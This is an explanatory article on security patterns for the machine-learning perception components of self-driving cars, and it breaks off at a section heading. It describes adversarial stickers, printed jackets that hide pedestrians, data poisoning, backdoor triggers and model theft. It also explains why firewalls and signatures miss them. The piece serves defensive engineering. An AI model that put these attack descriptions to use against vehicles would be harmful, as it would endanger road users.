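# Security design patterns for AI-based components in autonomous driving systems

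## What is a security pattern, and what in a self-driving car does it protect?

A security design pattern, or security pattern, is a documented, reusable solution to a recurring security problem. Software engineers took the idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, who wrote down proven solutions to common problems in the design of buildings and towns. The patterns of interest here protect a self-driving vehicle's AI components, which are the parts whose behaviour comes from training data, such as the detector that finds pedestrians in a camera image.

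These parts have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, traces the difference to the implicit rules that a model derives from the statistics of large data collections. Because no programmer wrote those rules, reviewers cannot search them for a faulty line. An attacker may not need to get inside the vehicle's systems. Paint on the road can misguide the car, and stickers on a stop sign can keep it from recognising the sign.

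### The parts of a pattern

Erich Gamma and his co-authors, whose 1994 book made patterns common in software, gave each pattern four essential parts: a name, a problem, a solution and consequences. *Security Patterns for Connected and Automated Automotive Systems* (Cheng, Doherty and colleagues, 2020) applied this scheme to cars. Its Firewall pattern addresses the problem that the small computers in a car (electronic control units, or ECUs) share a network with no built-in check on who sent a message, so an attacker who takes over the media player can threaten the other units. The solution is a filter between sender and receiver that looks up the sender's identity and the rules for that sender, inspects the content, and only then passes the message on. As a consequence, integrity improves because each module gets its own defence, but the checks take time in a system with real-time deadlines,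 may require extra hardware, and are hard to keep uniform when the ECUs come from many vendors.

An engineer needs that last part most, because it lets her judge whether a brake controller can tolerate the delay. Cheng and colleagues' full template has eleven fields, including constraints and known uses, but other writers use different templates. Cordeiro, Vasconcelos and Correia (2022) count more than 50 different section headings in descriptions of security patterns since 1997, and they name this inconsistency as one of the main reasons industry has been slow to adopt security patterns.

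A pattern is more specific than a principle. "Be reluctant to trust", one of ten principles that Cheng and colleagues attach to their patterns, sets a general aim but gives no structure for achieving it. A control is narrower than a pattern because it is one measure in one system, such as the rule table that stops the media player in a particular car model from sending messages to the brakes. A product, such as a supplier's firewall software, is something the manufacturer buys, and it may implement a pattern well, badly or only in part.

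Security patterns can prevent attacks, detect them, or mitigate their effects. The Authorization pattern prevents attacks by checking a requester's rights before granting access. An intrusion detection pattern compares network traffic with a baseline and flags deviations. A mitigation pattern limits the damage, for example by keeping spare resources ready in case an attacker floods one of them with requests. Many patterns serve more than one of these purposes, and tamper resistance serves all three.

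Most of the patterns in that automotive collection include prevention, but a review of defences for AI components found none that aim at it. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers research from 2017 to 2021 on feasible attacks against the AI in driving systems. Of the nine defences it found, six detect attacks and three make the model harder to fool, which it classes as mitigation.

### From camera pixels to the brakes

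The driving stack is the chain of steps that turns sensor readings into movement. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the camera records her as a patch of pixels, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) returns a cluster of points, and radar measures her distance and speed. Software then filters and synchronises these readings and may fuse them into a single representation of the scene.

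Next, in the perception stage, a neural network draws a box around the patch of pixels and labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence score, and a tracker links the boxes from successive images into a single moving object. Localisation supplies the car's position, so the software can tell whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a trajectory that stops short of her, and control converts the trajectory into braking.

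Not all of this is learned. Perception usually is, with convolutional networks for images and specialised networks for lidar points, though *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes even this stage as a mix of machine learning and hand-written rules. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists common choices for the other stages: recurrent and graph networks for prediction, geometric methods with some learned features for localisation, and various forms of reinforcement learning for planning and control. A language model drafted that list and the researchers checked it by hand, so it is a guide to current techniques rather than a record of what manufacturers install. Planning often contains fixed rules, because engineers can hard-code safety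 measures between separate modules. End-to-end designs lose that option because they use one learned model to turn sensor data into driving commands.

An error early in the chain can carry through to later stages, as it did in a fatal crash that involved no attack. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. At a steady speed, that is more than 110 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It labelled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, according to the board's preliminary findings (Fortune, 2018). By the time it determined that a collision was imminent,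 the situation exceeded the design specifications for its braking. The sensors had detected her early enough, and the failure came later in the chain.

### Where attacks enter

An attacker can cause the same kind of error on purpose, and can start well before the car is on the road. Gupta and Passerone divide the targets into data, model and input. The attacker needs different access for each, which matters when choosing a pattern because a defence helps little if it protects something the attacker doesn't need to access. The access requirements in the table below follow the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, except those for sensor spoofing, which follow Shen and colleagues.

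| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input to a model | Control over something the sensors observe | Stickers on a stop sign make the detector miss it |
| Data poisoning | The training data | A way to insert or change training samples | Mislabelled images teach a detector to overlook cyclists |
| Backdoor | Training first, the input later | Influence over training, plus a trigger on the road | A pattern on a roadside billboard sets off wrong steering |
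| Sensor spoofing | The sensor, ahead of every model | Equipment that sends false signals to the sensor | Laser pulses add points to the lidar data, and an obstacle appears |
| Model theft | The finished model | The ability to send inputs and read the outputs | A rival rebuilds a sign classifier from its answers |

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model errs on it. In an early formulation that NIST describes, the search for one is an optimisation problem:

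minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the original image, f is the model, δ is the change to the pixels and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The norm ‖δ‖₂ measures the size of the change, so the solution is the smallest change that produces that label. On a road, the attacker cannot edit pixels and has to alter an object instead. The alteration must keep working as distance, viewing angle and light vary.

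Solving the problem directly requires access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker has this access and full knowledge of how the system was built. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed a white-box attacker. That assumption grants the attacker a lot, but it is more realistic than it looks because an adversarial example built on one model often works on another. Model theft is therefore relevant to road safety. A stolen copy harms nobody by itself, but the thief can use it to develop white-box attacks.

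Data poisoning and backdoor attacks take place away from the vehicle. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger the attacker chooses. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because the test images do not contain the trigger. These attacks remain possible after the first version ships. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) assumes in its general picture of an AI system that developers keep retraining on data from daily operation. In a fleet of cars, this would give attackers on the street a way to influence the training data.

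The Firewall pattern does not protect against stickers that make a model misread a road sign, because the camera is a legitimate sender and its accurate image of the altered sign arrives intact. Authentication and encryption can establish where data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether a model will interpret it correctly.

### Security and safety

Security deals with harm that someone is trying to cause, rather than the unintended harm that safety covers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can append a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost always differ. But a checksum doesn't protect against an adversary, who can change the message and compute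 a new checksum to match. For that, the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key the adversary does not have.

Tests on ordinary roads resemble the checksum. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000. That figure is an average over situations as they happen to occur:

ordinary failure rate = E[ ℓ(f(x)) ]

where x is a situation drawn from normal traffic, ℓ equals 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average. An attacker does not draw from normal traffic. For each situation he picks, out of the set Δ of alterations he is able to make, the one that does the most harm:

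failure rate under attack = E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ)) ], with δ chosen from Δ

The second number can be close to 1 while the first stays at one in 10,000, because the inputs an attacker would construct almost never arise by chance. Another million miles of ordinary driving would improve the estimate of the first number but not of the second. NIST also describes "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause misclassification when added to most images and that carry over from one network design to another. A working attack can be repeated on every car that runs the same model, unlike a random fault, which affects one car on one day.

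The two fields overlap in their outcomes, since someone who hijacks a car can crash it. They also differ in what an engineer can promise. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that most progress in defending them is therefore empirical, meaning engineers adopt a measure because it appeared to work in tests. How far a defense for an AI component can be trusted depends heavily on what those tests were.

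### Levels of evidence, and attackers who adapt

A component-level result measures one model on its own, for example the share of stop signs it misses in a set of images. A system-level result measures how the vehicle behaves when the whole stack is running and the vehicle's actions affect what it senses next, for example whether it collides, misses a stop or leaves its lane. Researchers obtain system-level results with a real vehicle or in a simulator. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as any deviation from the system's functional or safety requirements, so a needless stop also counts as a failure.

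An attack can succeed at component level and fail at system level, or the reverse. A detector that processes ten images a second would have had 56 images of the pedestrian in Tempe. An attack that hides her in a third of them scores well at component level, but a tracker that bridges short gaps may never lose her. An attack that hides her in only ten images scores worse, but if those ten fall in the last second in which braking could help, the car hits her. Shen and colleagues tested attacks on stop-sign detection in simulation, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

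Even so, only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in their review had any system-level evaluation. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4 percent. The field has grown since, but system-level work was still scarce when Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for it. After filtering 9,748 search results strictly for venue and relevance, they were left with 21 papers. They also cite an earlier study in which successful attacks on models did not cause the vehicle to fail. According to that study, this was largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical facts such as how hard the car can brake and where its sensors sit.

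The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as the level of measurement. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a known defence, usually by targeting an assumption the defence relies on. If a car compares its lidar with its cameras to expose fake objects, an adaptive attacker deceives both at once. Shen and colleagues report that one such defence still detected the attack when its designers tested it this way. Only three of the eight defence papers in their review included any adaptive test. This omission is serious because, according to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences "evaluated under relatively weak adversarial models" that stronger attacks then broke.

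Security patterns are especially exposed to attackers who know the defence, because a pattern is published with its structure and weak points described for any engineer to reuse. A detection rate measured against an attacker who doesn't know the defence is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of the rate in real use.

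## Which patterns have been written down, and how well do they fit machine learning?

The published catalogues fall into two groups. Vehicle security specialists wrote one for the computers and networks inside connected cars, and software engineers wrote the other for any system that contains machine learning. Neither group covers a camera-based detector in a self-driving car well, although the detector belongs to both fields.

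### Patterns for the car's computers and networks

Cheng and colleagues sort their ten patterns by the communication they protect. Five cover messages between units inside the vehicle: Authorization, Firewall, Multilevel Security, Signature IDS (an intrusion detection system) and Tamper Resistance. Several of these make up for the lack of sender checks on the car's main internal network, the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which also lacks encryption. Multilevel Security assigns units to levels of trust, so the anti-lock brakes can reject a message from the diagnostic port. The remaining five cover traffic with other cars and roadside equipment: Blacklist, DDoS Redundancy (against attackers who flood a service with requests), Multi-Factor Authentication, Symmetric Encryption and Third-Party Validation.

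Cheng and colleagues took most of these solutions from recent research papers and related them to older security patterns from other kinds of software. At the suggestion of industrial partners, the template describes threats using STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Each type has a matching property that a defence should secure, such as integrity for tampering. Other fields record the limits that real-time deadlines and scarce hardware impose, and the consequences in eight areas, including confidentiality and cost.

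*SECPAT* (Plappert, Fenzl and colleagues, 2022) used the same template but started from known hacks. The security company Trend Micro had analysed four of them, on Jeep, Tesla and BMW cars between 2015 and 2018, and found a common sequence. The attackers entered the car's infotainment computer over Wi-Fi or the mobile network and took control of its operating system. They then loaded new firmware onto the gateway to the CAN bus, which let them reach other units. Each of the five SECPAT patterns targets steps in such a chain. Together, the patterns check software at start-up, watch the network for anomalies, make a unit answer a challenge before its message may cross into another part of the network, report security events to an operations centre, and add authentication and encryption to CAN messages.

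Machine learning appears in SECPAT only as a defence, in a classifier that checks whether network messages look normal. The patterns only partly protect a learned model. In the start-up check, each piece of software computes a short fingerprint of the next piece before handing over control, and a remote party compares the fingerprints with the expected values. If the measured software included the pedestrian detector, the check would expose a swapped model file. But it would miss a detector that someone had poisoned before the manufacturer shipped it, because the fingerprint would match the expected value.

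*Abstract Entity Patterns for Sensors and Actuators* (Thapa, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the learned parts of the car because it starts with the sensors. It describes what every sensor and actuator must contain, an actuator being a device, such as a brake, that turns a command into a physical action. It then derives concrete patterns for lidar and automatic emergency braking from these abstract ones. The lidar pattern covers the path of a laser pulse to an object and back, then through a light detector and an amplifier to become a digital measurement. It ends at the interface to the rest of the car, before any model has interpreted the measurements.

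The lidar pattern doesn't include an attacker either. Its requirements are accuracy, cost, reliability and performance in bad weather. Thapa and colleagues leave security to later work, in which they plan to split each use of a device into steps and list the threats to each step. That list could include laser pulses that imitate an obstacle, but it would not help with a model that misreads a genuine measurement unless they extend the pattern beyond the sensor.

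*Security analysis report v2* (AlZughbi and Braun, 2020), deliverable D3.8 of the EU research project SECREDAS, presents eleven "analysis patterns", which are methods for finding and repairing weaknesses in design patterns. One combines safety analysis with security analysis, and another divides a system into security zones. Each method came from a project partner, who applied it to at least one design pattern. The contents therefore depended partly on what the partners had time for, and two planned methods were dropped when the partners responsible for them turned to other work or ran short of capacity.

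A matrix in the deliverable lists 34 design patterns for cars, healthcare and railways, and marks 16 of them as having at least one analysis method. Input Validation and Sensor Data Fusion Architecture are the most relevant to a perception system, but none of the 34 names refers to a learned model.

### Patterns for machine-learning software

*Software Engineering Patterns for Machine Learning Applications (SEP4MLA)* (Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) collects fifteen patterns from the literature. According to *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023), which extends that work, Washizaki's group kept 38 of 80 candidate sources, extracted 33 patterns from them, and dropped more than half of those after quality checks.

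Most of the fifteen patterns help developers build and maintain a system. Data Lake, for example, keeps data in one store, as raw as possible. Washizaki and colleagues mention security patterns for machine learning as a separate kind, and they hardly discuss attackers in their own collection. In Data Flows Up, Model Flows Down, devices in the field send data or locally retrained models to a central server, which sends back an improved model. A manufacturer could use this pattern for a fleet of cars.

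Washizaki and colleagues advise developers to check first that the devices have enough computing power, that averaging the retrained models works, and that the shared update doesn't harm the local models. They don't consider a device that deliberately sends false data, and in one of their examples "adversarial example" means an ordinary false alarm or miss. Secure Aggregation, another of the fifteen patterns, encrypts each device's contribution so that the server can compute totals and averages without examining them individually. This protects drivers' privacy, but it would also hide a poisoned contribution from anyone looking for it.

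*Security Patterns for Machine Learning: The Data-Oriented Stages* (Zhang and Jaskolka, 2022) deals with attacks directly. According to Carleton University's *New Publication* (2023), the collection explains how to protect data collection, storage and preparation from known threats, in terms that people who aren't security experts can use. Poisoned images usually enter at these stages. The collection doesn't cover the training run, the finished model or attacks on the road, such as stickers on a sign.

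Heiland and colleagues made the broadest collection. Their first searches of academic databases and the open web returned 2,961 distinct results. After sorting these and following up references, they had 51 sources and 70 patterns, of which 36 were older software patterns adapted to AI and 34 were new. Nine patterns concern security and safety, and all nine are new. This suggests that engineers had not written up adaptations of older security patterns, such as Firewall or Authorization, as patterns for learned components.

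The search may explain part of the gap. Its terms included no security vocabulary, and Heiland and colleagues excluded results containing the word "recognition" to avoid papers on pattern recognition. That would also have removed work on traffic-sign recognition. The category is also loose. One of its nine patterns, Ethics Credentials, provides verifiable proof that a system meets ethical requirements. This may help users trust the system, but it does not stop an attack on the model.

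A limited search in October 2026 found no catalogue from 2025 or 2026 that joins the two families, though one may exist.

### The Firewall pattern in front of a camera

The Firewall pattern shows how far the automotive template can be applied to machine learning. The table below fills in the template's eleven fields twice. The middle column follows Cheng and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives new entries for a hypothetical firewall between the front camera and the model that detects road signs.

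| Field | Firewall between the car's computers | Firewall between camera and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Firewall, a structural pattern | Unchanged |
| Intent | Filter network traffic by predefined rules | Keep harmful images away from the detector |
| Motivation | A compromised media player threatens other units | Someone has altered a stop sign |
| Properties | Authentication, authorization, integrity, nonrepudiation | All four can hold while the detector errs |
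| Applicability | Prevention and detection | Depends on error rates that someone has to measure |
| Structure | Enforcement points, stores of identities and policies, content inspector | Same parts, but no known rule for the inspector |
| Behavior | Check identity, then policy, then content, then deliver | Unchanged |
| Constraints | Limited hardware, real-time deadlines, many vendors | Same, with far more data per message |
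| Consequences | Better integrity, at a cost in delay, hardware and management | Also missed attacks and false alarms |
| Known uses | A research proposal for firewalls on individual units | Needs evidence of its own |
| Related patterns | Authorization, Role-Based Access | Patterns that compare sensors or check a model's output |

The car approaches a stop sign on which an attacker has put stickers, and the camera sends an image to the detector. The firewall confirms that the camera's identity is genuine and that the policy allows it to send images to this detector. The content inspector confirms that the image has the right size, format and sequence number. All these checks are correct, so the image goes through, but the detector misses the sign. The firewall is still useful here because it would have stopped a compromised unit from sending invented images under its own identity.

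The difficulty lies in the rule for the content inspector. On the internal network, the inspector can apply a test of this form:

accept message m only if m ∈ A

Here A is the set of messages that a unit may properly send. An engineer can write A down, because a media player has few legitimate things to tell the rest of the car. For the camera, the inspector would have to reject the set of images on which an alteration makes the detector wrong:

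B = { x + δ : δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ≠ y }

As before, x is the original image, δ is one of the set Δ of alterations the attacker can make, and f is the detector. The new symbol y is the correct label. The inspector needs y to decide whether an image belongs to B. Finding y is the detector's job, so an inspector that could do it reliably would make the detector unnecessary.

A workable defence therefore has to approximate B. The engineer could train a second model to recognise altered images, but an adaptive attack could exploit that model's own weaknesses. She could instead compare the image with something the attacker has not touched, such as a map or the lidar data. Third-Party Validation already applies this idea to messages between cars. A receiver compares a message with what trusted nodes elsewhere in the network have received, and discards it if the two differ too much.

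A designer could also put the rule after the detector instead of before it, a pattern Washizaki and colleagues call Encapsulate ML Models Within Rule-base Safeguards. The model outputs its answer with an estimate of its uncertainty, and a fixed rule weighs the chance of an error against the harm it would do. In their example, when the model's uncertainty about a traffic sign at an intersection is high, the car checks its GPS position or slows down to gain time for more images. A person can write such a rule because a detector's outputs are few and have clear meanings, unlike the millions of pixel values in an image.

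This safeguard depends on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Washizaki and colleagues recommend it for risks that people know about but don't fully understand, and say it does not apply to "unknown-unknown" risks. An adversarial example that produces a wrong label with high confidence would not trigger the safeguard, because it activates only when confidence is low.

The consequences field changes the most. An engineer can check a fixed rule on network messages in advance, but any practical image inspector will be wrong some of the time. Suppose it wrongly rejects one normal image in 10,000. A camera taking ten images a second would then trigger 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car met one altered sign in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be 36,000 false alarms for each genuine attack. The engineer could require an alarm on three images in a row before the car reacts, but successive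 images look alike, so errors tend to come in runs. The car would also travel about 4 metres between the first image and the third at 45 mph.

False alarms matter more for an image inspector than for a firewall on the internal network. The firewall can often drop a suspicious message with little harm, but a car that drops camera images loses information about its surroundings. The template has an entry for availability, which Cheng and colleagues omit for Firewall but use for Blacklist to warn that the list may shut out harmless participants. The entry for an image inspector should give the same warning and state how often the inspector rejects harmless images.

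The template doesn't prompt its users for that number. The intrusion detection pattern in SECPAT may contain a learned classifier, and Plappert and colleagues list its computing load and hardware cost among the consequences, but not how often it misjudges a message. They recognise that fully automatic detection is rarely feasible in a car's network, so they have human operators outside the vehicle verify the reported events. Human review suits an intrusion that unfolds over hours, but it is too slow to correct a misread stop sign three seconds ahead.

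A template for learned components would need fields that Cheng and colleagues did not include: what the attacker can alter, how much the attacker knows about the defence, and the measured rates of missed attacks and false alarms, with and without an adaptive attack. The entry should also name the model version, because retraining changes f and therefore the set B, so results for one version of a detector may not hold for the next.

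### When does a defence count as a pattern?

Calling a solution a "pattern" implies that it has been used in practice. Thapa and colleagues say the Known Uses field should list at least three such uses. Their own functional patterns easily meet this standard. For automatic emergency braking, they name systems in cars from Tesla, Subaru, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, among others.

The automotive security patterns have a weaker record. Cheng and colleagues cite a single research proposal as the known use of Firewall, and most of their other entries also rest on proposals. For Symmetric Encryption, they cite a scheme for messages between vehicles whose designers reported almost no network delay in simulations. Firewalls and encryption have long been proven in other computer systems, but it is still unclear whether they work within a car's deadlines and budget.

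SECPAT is better placed in this respect. Cars already contain the kind of hardware security chip that its start-up check uses. AUTOSAR, a software standard for vehicles, specifies a protocol for intrusion reporting and a lighter form of SECPAT's message protection. These specifications show that the ideas have moved beyond research, though they don't prove that anyone has implemented them.

Defences for learned models have fewer established patterns to draw on. Of the 70 patterns that Heiland and colleagues collected, 42 appear in only one source and another nine in only two. The researchers required each pattern to have a name, a problem and a solution, but did not require evidence that anyone had used it. Many developers use no patterns at all. In a survey by Washizaki's group, 31 percent of machine-learning practitioners said that they solve design problems ad hoc.

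Even the number of sources for a pattern can mislead. The rule-based safeguard is among the most frequently mentioned patterns in the collection, with five sources. But at least three of these are studies that gather patterns from elsewhere, and two of those three belong to the same project by Washizaki's group. The pattern's catalogue entry lists no examples. Washizaki and colleagues give the intersection example, but only as something a system could do, and they cite no vehicle that does it.

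Defences against adversarial examples have also not stayed proven for long. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, described most of them as "caught in an arms-race", which matches NIST's account of their history. A design that its inventors tested once, against the attacks known at the time, is a research result. It may fit the template perfectly, with a clear problem, structure and list of consequences, but "candidate pattern" would be a more accurate name for it than "pattern".

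Thapa and colleagues would object to the emphasis on tests. They argue that measuring one implementation proves nothing about a pattern, because engineers can build the same pattern in many ways. They see a pattern as a suggestion to the designer, which practitioners ultimately validate by using it. Validation through use is reasonable for a lidar or a brake, since everyday driving soon exposes a bad design.

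It works less well for security, because years of ordinary driving can pass without an attack that would test the defence. Firewalls earned their reputation on networks that people were attacking. The argument about implementations is also weaker when a test fails. A successful test supports only the version that the engineers tested, but if an attack exploits the structure of a pattern, such as its reliance on the model's own estimate of uncertainty, other implementations with that structure may be vulnerable too.

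Companies may also use security patterns more than the published record shows. Cheng and colleagues report that their industrial partners have developed additional patterns for internal use and now use the published ones in their development process. Some candidate patterns may therefore already have the three uses that Thapa and colleagues ask for, in projects that no public catalogue describes.

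## How is a pattern chosen, and how is the choice justified to a regulator?

Carmakers choose security measures through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure defined in ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. TARA starts with a diagram of the system and ends with a decision about each threat, and the engineer picks a pattern near the end. The records of these steps help the manufacturer justify its choices to the authority that approves the vehicle.

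The standard specifies the steps but not the methods, so two teams can both follow it correctly and choose different patterns. It prescribes no ready-made solutions and has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026).

### From a system diagram to a pattern

*Enabling the Automation of Safety and Security Co-Analysis through Lightweight Semantics* (Gil Dantas, 2024) lists seven activities in TARA: identifying assets, rating impact, identifying threat scenarios, analysing attack paths, rating attack feasibility, determining risk, and deciding how to treat it. The thesis follows a perception component that sends a list of obstacles to the planner.

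The engineer starts from a diagram of the components and their connections and marks the assets, which are the things whose compromise could cause damage. The obstacle list is an asset whose integrity needs protection. If someone corrupts the list, the car may drive too close to other road users, which is the damage scenario. The engineer rates its impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy.

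Gil Dantas takes the safety rating from the safety engineers' existing analysis. They gave this hazard the highest classes for severity of injury and difficulty of control, so its safety impact is severe. Their analysis also suggests the threat, since a component that outputs wrong values corresponds to an attack on integrity, and one that stops working corresponds to an attack on availability. The threat scenario here is tampering with the obstacle list, and the attack path runs from perception to planning.

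Next comes feasibility, on a scale from high to very low. One method estimates the attacker's effort from the time, knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity that the attack needs. The engineer then combines the two ratings:

risk = r(impact, feasibility)

The function r is usually a table that the company draws up. A severe impact combined with high feasibility gives the highest risk value. The company may then avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

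If the company decides to reduce the risk, it sets a security goal, such as protecting the obstacle list from tampering, and looks for a pattern that achieves it. Message Authentication fits because it protects integrity against attackers who are already inside the system. The perception component signs each list with a private key, and the planner checks the signature with the matching public key. The pattern adds requirements, including a secure way to give the planner that public key. The engineer then rates the attack again with the pattern in place, and any remaining risk needs further treatment or someone's explicit acceptance.

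Suppose a pedestrian wears a jacket with a printed pattern that hides her from the detector. The perception component leaves her out of its list of detected objects and signs the list. The planner finds the signature valid, and the car drives on. Message Authentication worked as designed, but it did not reduce the risk from the jacket. The mistake is in the threat scenario, which included tampering with the list but not a list that was already wrong when it was signed.

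The feasibility rating can mislead too. Marques and colleagues describe an alternative method that rates attacks as more feasible the more remotely they can be carried out. That makes sense for hacking, where a remote attack may reach thousands of cars. The jacket has to be in front of the car, so this method would rate it lower, even though its wearer needs no access to the vehicle and the same print may work on every car with that model. Estimating effort suits this case better, because designing the print may take expertise and a copy of the model, but wearing it takes neither.

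### A pedestrian detector under STRIDE

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, analyzed the threats to a whole machine-learning system. Their framework adds security tasks and roles to MLOps, the practice of building, deploying and maintaining machine-learning models in production. They applied it to VLPD, a pedestrian detector that uses a pretrained vision-language model to label the parts of a street scene without human annotators.

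Their data-flow diagram has sixteen elements: two external entities, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. One external entity (EE-1) supplies raw images through data flow DF-1, and the other (EE-2) supplies pretrained models. Process P-1 extracts features from the images, P-2 generates labels for training, P-3 trains the detector, and P-4 is the detector in use.

For each element, the team considered all six STRIDE threat types. A security engineer used known attacks to judge how likely each threat was, an architect assessed its impact, and an operations engineer estimated its consequences for operation. In the resulting matrix, each cell's letter shows the likelihood and its colour shows the severity of the impact. The table below shows the likelihoods for five of the sixteen elements.

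| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE-1, raw images | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| EE-2, pretrained models | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| DF-1, incoming images | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| P-3, training | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
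| P-4, detector in use | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

Of the 96 cells in the full matrix, six are rated high, 42 medium and 48 low. Five of the six high ratings concern the raw images or how they enter the system, which is plausible because poisoned training images and adversarial examples both enter that way.

The rating for the detector in use is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues write that the deployment phase "faces high risk from adversarial examples", but in their matrix they rate P-4 only medium for tampering and low for spoofing. The two may be consistent, because the letters give likelihood alone, and a medium likelihood with a severe impact could still amount to a high risk. They may also have counted adversarial examples at EE-1, because their discussion of spoofing includes attackers who feed manipulated images into the system there.

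Even on the more charitable reading, the matrix is a poor guide to protecting the detector. All fourteen elements other than EE-1 and DF-1 have the same medium likelihood of tampering, so the tampering column does not distinguish the deployed model from a data store. An engineer who addressed the threats to P-4 in order of likelihood would deal with denial of service before adversarial examples.

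Zhang and colleagues then set six security goals and assigned ten controls to them. The right-hand column below is a new assessment of what each control would do about the pedestrian in the printed jacket.

| Goal | Controls | Effect on the jacket attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | SC-1 data encryption, SC-2 access controls | Make it harder to steal the model and design the print |
| Integrity | SC-3 adversarial training, SC-4 input validation, SC-5 checksums and digital signatures | SC-3 and SC-4 may help; SC-5 does not, because the image is authentic |
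| Availability | SC-6 redundancy and failover, SC-7 protection against denial of service | SC-6 helps only if something exposes the error and the print does not fool the backup |
| Authentication | SC-8 multi-factor authentication | None |
| Authorization | SC-9 policy enforcement | None |
| Accountability | SC-10 audit trails and monitoring | May help investigators afterwards |

Only two of the ten controls act directly on the attack. The high rating for spoofed images could easily lead someone to choose the wrong control, SC-8. It is listed as the answer to spoofing, but it verifies users' identities with a password, a token and a biometric check, and the pedestrian does not log in to the system.

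A data scientist showed that a simple method of computing adversarial examples could fool the detector. The team then made robustness a priority and chose adversarial training, which means including such examples in the training data. The experiment gave the team a reason for this control that the likelihood ratings had not.

The requirements behind the controls vary in precision. "Enhancing model robustness" has no pass mark, though the team's security policy adds a numerical threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences on a set of street images, but they did not rate the threats again with the controls in place, so their analysis goes from diagram to control without assessing the remaining risk.

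### Does STRIDE have a place for attacks on a learned function?

Several attacks on AI components fit STRIDE well. Data poisoning is tampering, and model theft is information disclosure. Adversarial objects are harder to classify. Marques and colleagues quote a definition of tampering as modifying something "on disk, network, memory, or elsewhere", and "elsewhere" could include a jacket or a road sign. An analyst who reads the category that broadly will at least record the threat.

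The analyst next turns to the property that STRIDE pairs with tampering, which is integrity. Engineers usually protect integrity by checking whether data has changed since it left its source, but the image of the jacket would pass that check. The fault is in what the model infers from the image, which none of STRIDE's six properties covers directly.

STRIDE is still useful as a checklist for the rest of the system. For every learned component, the analyst should add a question that STRIDE lacks: could an authentic input produce a wrong output, and who could arrange such an input? For P-4, the analyst would then list the jacket as a separate threat. The engineer would look for patterns that address inference, such as comparison with another sensor, instead of patterns that verify identity.

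STRIDE also does not describe how an attacker would proceed, but catalogues of attacks partly do. The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains, has more than 500 entries with details such as an attack's steps, likelihood, severity and required skills. Marques and colleagues linked these entries to the STRIDE categories in a database. An engineer who has identified a spoofing threat can look up matching attacks, use their steps to build an attack path, and estimate feasibility from their likelihood and required skills.

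Marques and colleagues applied the method to an example from ISO/SAE 21434, in which attackers use a car's Bluetooth connection to interfere with its headlamps. The catalogue suits this example because many products use Bluetooth, and attacks on it carry over from one to another. The method also uses the catalogue's severity entries to rate impact, but these are less suitable because a general catalogue cannot specify whether the attacked unit controls the radio or the brakes. Analysts reach the catalogue through STRIDE, so if they miss a threat at that stage, they have no category to look up.

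MITRE has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, which includes poisoning training data and evading a deployed model. It is a better starting point for the jacket because it treats the model itself as a target. Neither catalogue gives the likelihood of an attack on a particular car, so the manufacturer has to estimate that from tests of its own model and from what attackers stand to gain.

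### When one pattern creates work for another

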